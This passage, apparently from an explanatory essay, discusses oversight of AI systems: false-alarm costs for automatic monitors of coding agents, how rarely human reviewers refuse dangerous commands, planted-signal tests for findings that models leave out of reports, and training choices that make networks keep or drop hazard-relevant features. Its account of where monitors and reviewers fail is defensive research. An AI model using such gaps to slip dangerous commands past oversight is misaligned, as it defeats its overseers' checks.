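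The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what happens after an alarm. In auto mode, a false alarm usually causes only one retry, because the agent receives the reason for the block and tries another approach. Blocking a user's request is more disruptive, and Kramár and colleagues set their probes' thresholds by weighting false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as misses.

### People as the last check

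If a person spends two minutes on each of the full monitor's alarms in the example, reviewing them all takes about 136 hours, or more than an hour and a half for each real alarm. People may also stop looking carefully when nearly everything they review is harmless.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of requests for permission. In a study, it gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the automatic monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

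The published counts also show that adding people to the automatic monitor would hardly have helped. The monitor alone missed 116 commands, and people caught 6 of those, so both missed 110, or 10.4% of the total. If their misses were independent, both would have missed 9.5%. The people's errors were therefore almost independent of the monitor's, with a correlation of only about 0.09, but people missed too many commands to add much.

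Anthropic ran this study to support a change to its own product, and the testers worked in an environment where a bad command could not harm their own projects. People may be more careful with their own work or with decisions that seem more important. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its permission requests. A reviewer who sees a few important decisions may therefore catch more problems than a reviewer who sees every command.

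People can also rely too much on a report that contains no warning. Suppose 2% of scans show a collapsed lung, and a model asked about a nodule mentions the collapse in one in five of those scans. The GPT models in Shin's repeated test reported an urgent finding roughly that often. If the model's report doesn't mention a collapsed lung, the probability that there is one falls only from 2% to 1.6%. If the model reported 95% of collapsed lungs, a report that didn't mention one would lower the probability to 0.1%.

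## Designing evaluations and training environments

Monitoring is easier when the system has kept the features the monitor needs. Designers can use the separation condition to check this before training. Training pushes a system to distinguish two situations only if some task has different correct answers for them, so designers can list the pairs of situations they worry about and look for a task that separates each pair.

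### Checking pairs of situations

Each pair consists of two situations that differ in one feature. The designers first check whether the sensors respond differently to the two, because training can't recover a feature that never reaches the input. They then look for a training task with a different right answer in each situation. For an agent trained on reward, the best action or the expected reward has to differ. If they find such a task, they check how often both situations come up and how heavily the task penalizes a mistake. If they find none, they can add a task or mark the pair for separate monitoring.

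Suppose a warehouse robot with a camera and lidar carries boxes between shelves. Its designers train it in a simulator, with a reward for each delivery and a penalty for each collision. The simulated people stand still, and hitting one brings the same penalty as hitting any other obstacle.

| Pair | Does a training task separate it? | What the designers could do |
|---|---|---|
| Clear aisle / pallet in the aisle | Yes, often, through the collision penalty | Test as usual |
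| Box secure on the robot / box sliding off | Yes, because a dropped box earns nothing, but sliding is very rare | Show sliding boxes more often, or penalise drops more |
| Stack of boxes / person of the same size | No, both stay still and cost the same to hit | Make people move, and penalise passing close to them |
| Clear fire exit / fire exit blocked by a pallet | No, the robot never uses the exit | Add a reporting task, or watch the exit with a fixed camera |
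| Sealed box with a sound battery / with an overheating one | No, and the sensors can't tell them apart | Add a heat sensor first, then a task or an alarm |

Even when a task separates a pair, training may not correct mistakes in rare situations, such as the sliding box or KataGo's cyclic groups, because those mistakes add so little to the average error. If sliding boxes appear in 1 in 100,000 camera frames, raising their share to 1 in 100 makes missing them count about 1,000 times as much in training.

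Engineers at Bosch describe the same problem in self-driving cars. Standard training weights every example equally, whereas safety engineers calculate risk by multiplying how often a hazard occurs by how severe it is. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2023) note that developers can account for severity in training by weighting severe cases more heavily or including more of them.

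The designers can't use the check to predict what the robot will miss. If the answer is "no", nothing in training forces the distinction, but a network may keep it anyway. Even if the answer is "yes", the robot might recognise a sliding box in a bright aisle and miss one in a dark aisle. Nobody could list every such context, because with 20 yes/no features, about 10.5 million pairs of situations differ in exactly one of them. The designers still have to test the trained robot by changing a feature and observing whether its behaviour changes.

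Designers will also leave some features off the list. Abrecht and colleagues consider it practically impossible to identify every relevant property of the open road. ISO 21448, a safety standard for automated driving, therefore requires developers to show that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and to keep monitoring vehicles once they are in use.

### Testing for signals that the instructions don't mention

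A test that scores only named targets can't reveal the omission of anything else. If two models describe every lung nodule correctly but only one also mentions collapsed lungs, a nodule test gives them the same score. In Shin's study, the two GPT models completed the nodule work-up but left out the urgent finding in 69% to 75% of texts. A nodule test would have counted all of these texts as passes.

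To reveal such omissions, evaluators have to plant signals that the instructions don't mention. A system can leave a planted signal unreported for several reasons, and evaluators need a separate control for each.

| Control | Explanation for silence, or for a report, that it tests |
|---|---|
| Give the same input with an open instruction | The system can't report the signal at all |
| Include matching inputs without the signal | The system reports such signals everywhere |
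| Score the requested task too | The system refused, or returned nothing |
| Use separate sessions, and keep hints out of the narrow instruction | An earlier question gave the signal away |
| Permit the system to report or use anything it finds | The system thought that doing so was forbidden |
| Have people or models outside the test judge complete answers | The judge missed the report, or shares the system's blind spot |

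If a model misses the signal even under the open instruction, the evaluators should ask about it directly. A correct answer shows that the signal was available, provided the model doesn't also answer "yes" when the signal is absent. If the model misses the signal even when asked directly, a broader instruction is unlikely to help, and the evaluators need to find out whether the signal was lost at the sensor, in encoding or in use. Either way, the case should count as a failure, because the user receives no warning.

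Shin combined the inputs with and without a signal into a standard measure of detection:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve. For example, a model that reports a star in 90% of the images that contain one and 36% of those that don't has a d′ of 1.28 + 0.36, or 1.64. A model that reports stars equally often whether or not they are present has a d′ of zero. Under the open instruction, the four models in Shin's image test scored between 1.38 and 2.32, so their reports reflected real detection despite the false alarms.

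To show with 95% confidence that a system omits fewer than 1% of planted signals, evaluators need 299 independent signals without a single omission. Even then, the result covers only the kinds of signal they thought to plant. They can widen the range by drawing on incident reports and by having people who did not train the system plant the signals. They also need to keep some kinds of signal secret from developers, because a system trained to report one signal may still omit variants of it. KataGo, for example, lost to new cyclic attacks after being trained against earlier ones.

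### Features that agents learn to ignore

Adding tasks to preserve features goes against much reinforcement learning research, which tries to remove "irrelevant" features so that agents can cope with new backgrounds. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) says that a representation should encode what the task needs and stay the same when noise or distractions change. In its example of a self-driving car, the colours of buildings and the types of roadside tree are irrelevant. Echchahed and Castro warn that too much information slows learning, while too little prevents the agent from finding the best policy.

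Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, trained encoders with bisimulation, so that two states had similar representations if they led to similar rewards and next states. In a simulated highway task, the encoder learned to ignore clouds, weather and the time of day. This helps a car drive in different weather and light. But someone overseeing a real car may need to know that it is raining, because rain makes roads slippery even if the simulated rain did not.

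A system can meet both aims if its policy ignores a feature that another part of the system keeps. The networks trained on the bird game came close to this. Some methods build a similar division into the network.

### Splitting an image into two branches

SMG, which Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2024), in *Focus On What Matters*, introduced, has one encoder for the foreground and another for the background. Each has a decoder that turns its representation back into an image. The foreground decoder also produces a mask M, with a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. SMG then combines the two images into a reconstruction of the original:

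image = M × foreground + (1 − M) × background

The policy receives only the foreground representation, and several training objectives push the relevant content into it. The foreground representation has to predict the value of actions, and the action the agent took has to be recoverable from two successive representations. A further objective fixes the share of the image that the mask may cover, so that the foreground branch can't take in the whole image. SMG also replaces the area outside the mask with random pictures and trains the agent to keep the same mask and values.

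In one test, a robot arm had to put a peg into a box after the colours and textures of the background and table changed. SMG averaged 234 over the training setting and five altered ones. The next best method averaged 116, although it scored nearly as well as SMG in the training setting (227, compared with 237 for SMG). In simulated movement tasks with difficult video backgrounds, removing the limit on the mask lowered performance by 30% on average, and removing the objective that kept values stable lowered it by 56%.

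SMG's background branch might help a monitor find features that the policy ignores, but the study didn't test this. The mask can also leave out a relevant object. SMG then replaces that object with random pictures during training, which teaches the policy to ignore it. The paper warns that SMG may do worse when many objects matter, such as on a street with many pedestrians.

### What different auxiliary objectives keep

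Designers add an auxiliary objective to the main objective to shape the network's representation. Reconstruction is a common choice and may seem the safest for oversight, because the network has to reproduce the whole image. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (2021) describes the resulting representations as reusable across tasks but liable to store distracting details.

Reconstruction preserves large features better than small ones, because large areas contribute more to the error. In a 64 × 64 pixel image, a 2 × 2 pixel warning lamp covers only about 0.1% of the area. *TaskSense* (2026) notes that agents trained with reconstruction do much worse when the relevant objects occupy only a small part of a cluttered image.

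| Auxiliary objective | What it favours keeping | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the whole image | Whatever covers many pixels | Small objects |
| Reconstruct only a chosen region | Content inside the region | Everything outside it |
| Predict the action from two successive states | Things the agent controls | Events it doesn't cause |
| Match each state to what follows it | Things that help predict the future | Sudden events |
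| Match differences in reward and next states | Things that affect reward | Hazards that the reward ignores |

*Segment to Focus* (2026) restricts reconstruction to a region around the agent. The network gets no training signal from the distracting pixels outside that region, and its predictions there become a blurry texture. The paper describes this as intended, so the blind spot is in effect deliberate. Other methods drop the decoder entirely. *Contrastive World Models* (2026) trains each state to be informative about future observations. It reports that, in small-scale experiments, this approach matched the reconstruction-based agent Dreamer in plain scenes and clearly beat it once distractions appeared.

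A test with known features shows more directly which features such choices preserve. In *StarWM*, Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2026) used a simulated shape whose colour, outline and size depended on the agent's actions. Its position changed randomly at every step, and random video played behind it. They probed each model's representation immediately after the model saw an image and again after it had predicted 15 steps ahead without further images.

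DreamerV3, which reconstructs whole images, encoded the random position almost perfectly, but its information about the outline fell sharply over the 15 steps. StarWM, which like SMG sends the background to a separate branch, kept the colour, outline and size almost perfectly but discarded most of the information about position. When the shape moved along a predictable path instead, StarWM kept the shape's position too.

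StarWM keeps what is controllable or predictable, so it may miss a hazard that is neither, such as a child who runs in front of a car without warning. Adding reward prediction improved StarWM's tracking of relevant objects that the agent didn't control, but this could help with a hazard only if the reward depended on it.

### More practice with a cue, or more use for it

Designers can also change the environment. In *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning*, Liu and Borisyuk (2024) trained agents to reach a hidden target in a maze. A pink wall blocked a shortcut in some episodes and was absent in the others. Each agent trained with a fixed probability that the shortcut was open. When that probability was low, the agent often saw the wall but rarely had a chance to benefit from its absence.

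Early in training, the agents that saw the wall most often encoded it better. Later, agents that had learned to use the shortcut overtook them. By the end, agents whose shortcut was open in at least 30% of episodes used it nearly every time it was open, while agents whose shortcut was open in 10% of episodes used it about half the time. Liu and Borisyuk conclude that using a cue to plan a route strengthens its representation more than seeing it often does.

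This fits the warehouse example, in which the reward distinguishes a sliding box from a secure one but the situation comes up too rarely. But Liu and Borisyuk measured the encoding of the wall by comparing activity in episodes with and without it. Agents that use the shortcut also follow different routes in those two kinds of episode, so part of the difference in activity may reflect the route. Every agent also had some reason to notice the wall, so the study doesn't show what happens to a cue that never affects the reward.

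### Whether more tasks reduce blind spots

More varied tasks should help if they depend on different features. Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, prove a version of this for continuous quantities. Suppose a system sees noisy evidence about a point and, for each of several lines, has to estimate the probability that the point lies on a given side. A probability near 50% means the point is close to the line, so each estimate reveals the point's distance from that line. With lines in enough different directions, these distances determine where the point is.

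In two dimensions, two crossing lines are enough to determine a point's position, but twenty parallel lines reveal only one coordinate. The proof assumes the system's probabilities are exactly right. In experiments, trained networks also learned representations from which a linear probe could read the point's position.

In *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test of the effect of adding tasks. They trained small networks on 1 to 16 tasks about whole numbers, such as addition, or about permutations (reorderings of a list), then probed the networks for properties that no training task had covered. The table gives the average share of variance that the probes explained in transformers.

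| Training tasks | Whole numbers | Permutations |
|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | Not given | 0.215 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.207 |
| 8 | Not given | 0.308 |
| 16 | 0.371 | 0.301 |

Training on eight permutation tasks made the other properties easier to read than in an untrained network, but training on one did not. Even with eight, the probes left most of the variance unexplained. A simpler network trained only on the whole-number tasks showed no such improvement.

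For learning a new task, the choice of training tasks mattered more than their number. After 20 examples of subtracting one from a number, transformers trained on eight tasks got 72% right, and those trained on four got 0.3%. The eight tasks included adding one to a number, and without that task accuracy fell to 17%. Transformers trained on all 16 tasks got 21%.

Extra tasks can also interfere with later learning. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained a transformer on seven geometric tasks about real cities, then added 100 invented cities by fine-tuning it on one task. The model could use the new cities in all the other tasks when it was fine-tuned on computing angles, but only for distances when it was fine-tuned on computing distances. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) reports that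 reinforcement learning agents trained on more varied layouts, objects and task structures did better when they first encountered new ones, but that the variety made it harder for them to keep learning new tasks.

The number of environments is also a doubtful measure of variety. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) points out that developers often measure variety by task descriptions or subject areas, which may not reflect the abilities a model learns. Training the robot in a thousand warehouses that differ only in their shelves would still give it no practice in noticing a blocked fire exit.

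None of these experiments measured whether varied training made a system miss fewer safety-relevant signals. The probes show that more information became readable, but a system doesn't necessarily use it. Engländer and colleagues' comparison of narrowly fine-tuned agents doesn't settle the question either. A direct test would train the same system with and without the extra tasks, then plant signals that none of those tasks involved.

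### The price of keeping a feature

Adding tasks requires more training data. Meng and colleagues gave every network the same total training, about 1.28 million examples. If they divided these equally, each of 16 tasks got about 80,000. Doubling the training of the 16-task transformers raised their accuracy at subtracting one from 21% to 36%, so too little practice per task was probably part of the reason they did poorly. Rare situations require even more data. If sliding boxes appear in 1 in 100,000 frames, the warehouse robot's designers would need 100 million frames of ordinary operation to collect 1,000 examples, so they would have to stage or simulate most of them.

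Extra features also compete for capacity. In the earlier example with two percepts, an animal could encode predators only if it stopped encoding food. A large network has much more capacity, and none of these studies measured how much of it one extra feature uses.

An agent can perform much worse at its task if every feature enters the representation it uses for planning. In *World Models with Configurable Perception*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested agents on three simulated control tasks with up to eight added moving objects that resembled the target. With eight such objects, existing methods kept on average only 42% of the success rate they had in clean scenes, even when they had trained in equally cluttered ones. The paper's own method, ConfigWM, kept 84%. It uses a written description of the task to decide which parts of the image enter the planning representation.

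A written description can leave out a hazard, just as a narrow prompt can. But ConfigWM processes the image with a general-purpose encoder before it applies the description, so a monitor could read the activations between these two steps or rerun the second step with a description of the hazard. Rerunning it would take more computation and probably more training examples. Shen and colleagues tested neither option.

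Separate monitoring avoids the competition inside the network but needs resources of its own. Shin's critic needs one more model call per report, and at the false-alert rate in Shin's test, it would produce about 1,250 false alerts for every 10,000 reports on scans with no urgent finding. Other pairs take fewer resources to monitor. A fixed camera pointed at the warehouse's fire exit doesn't interfere with the robot's training and works even if the robot never learns what an exit is.
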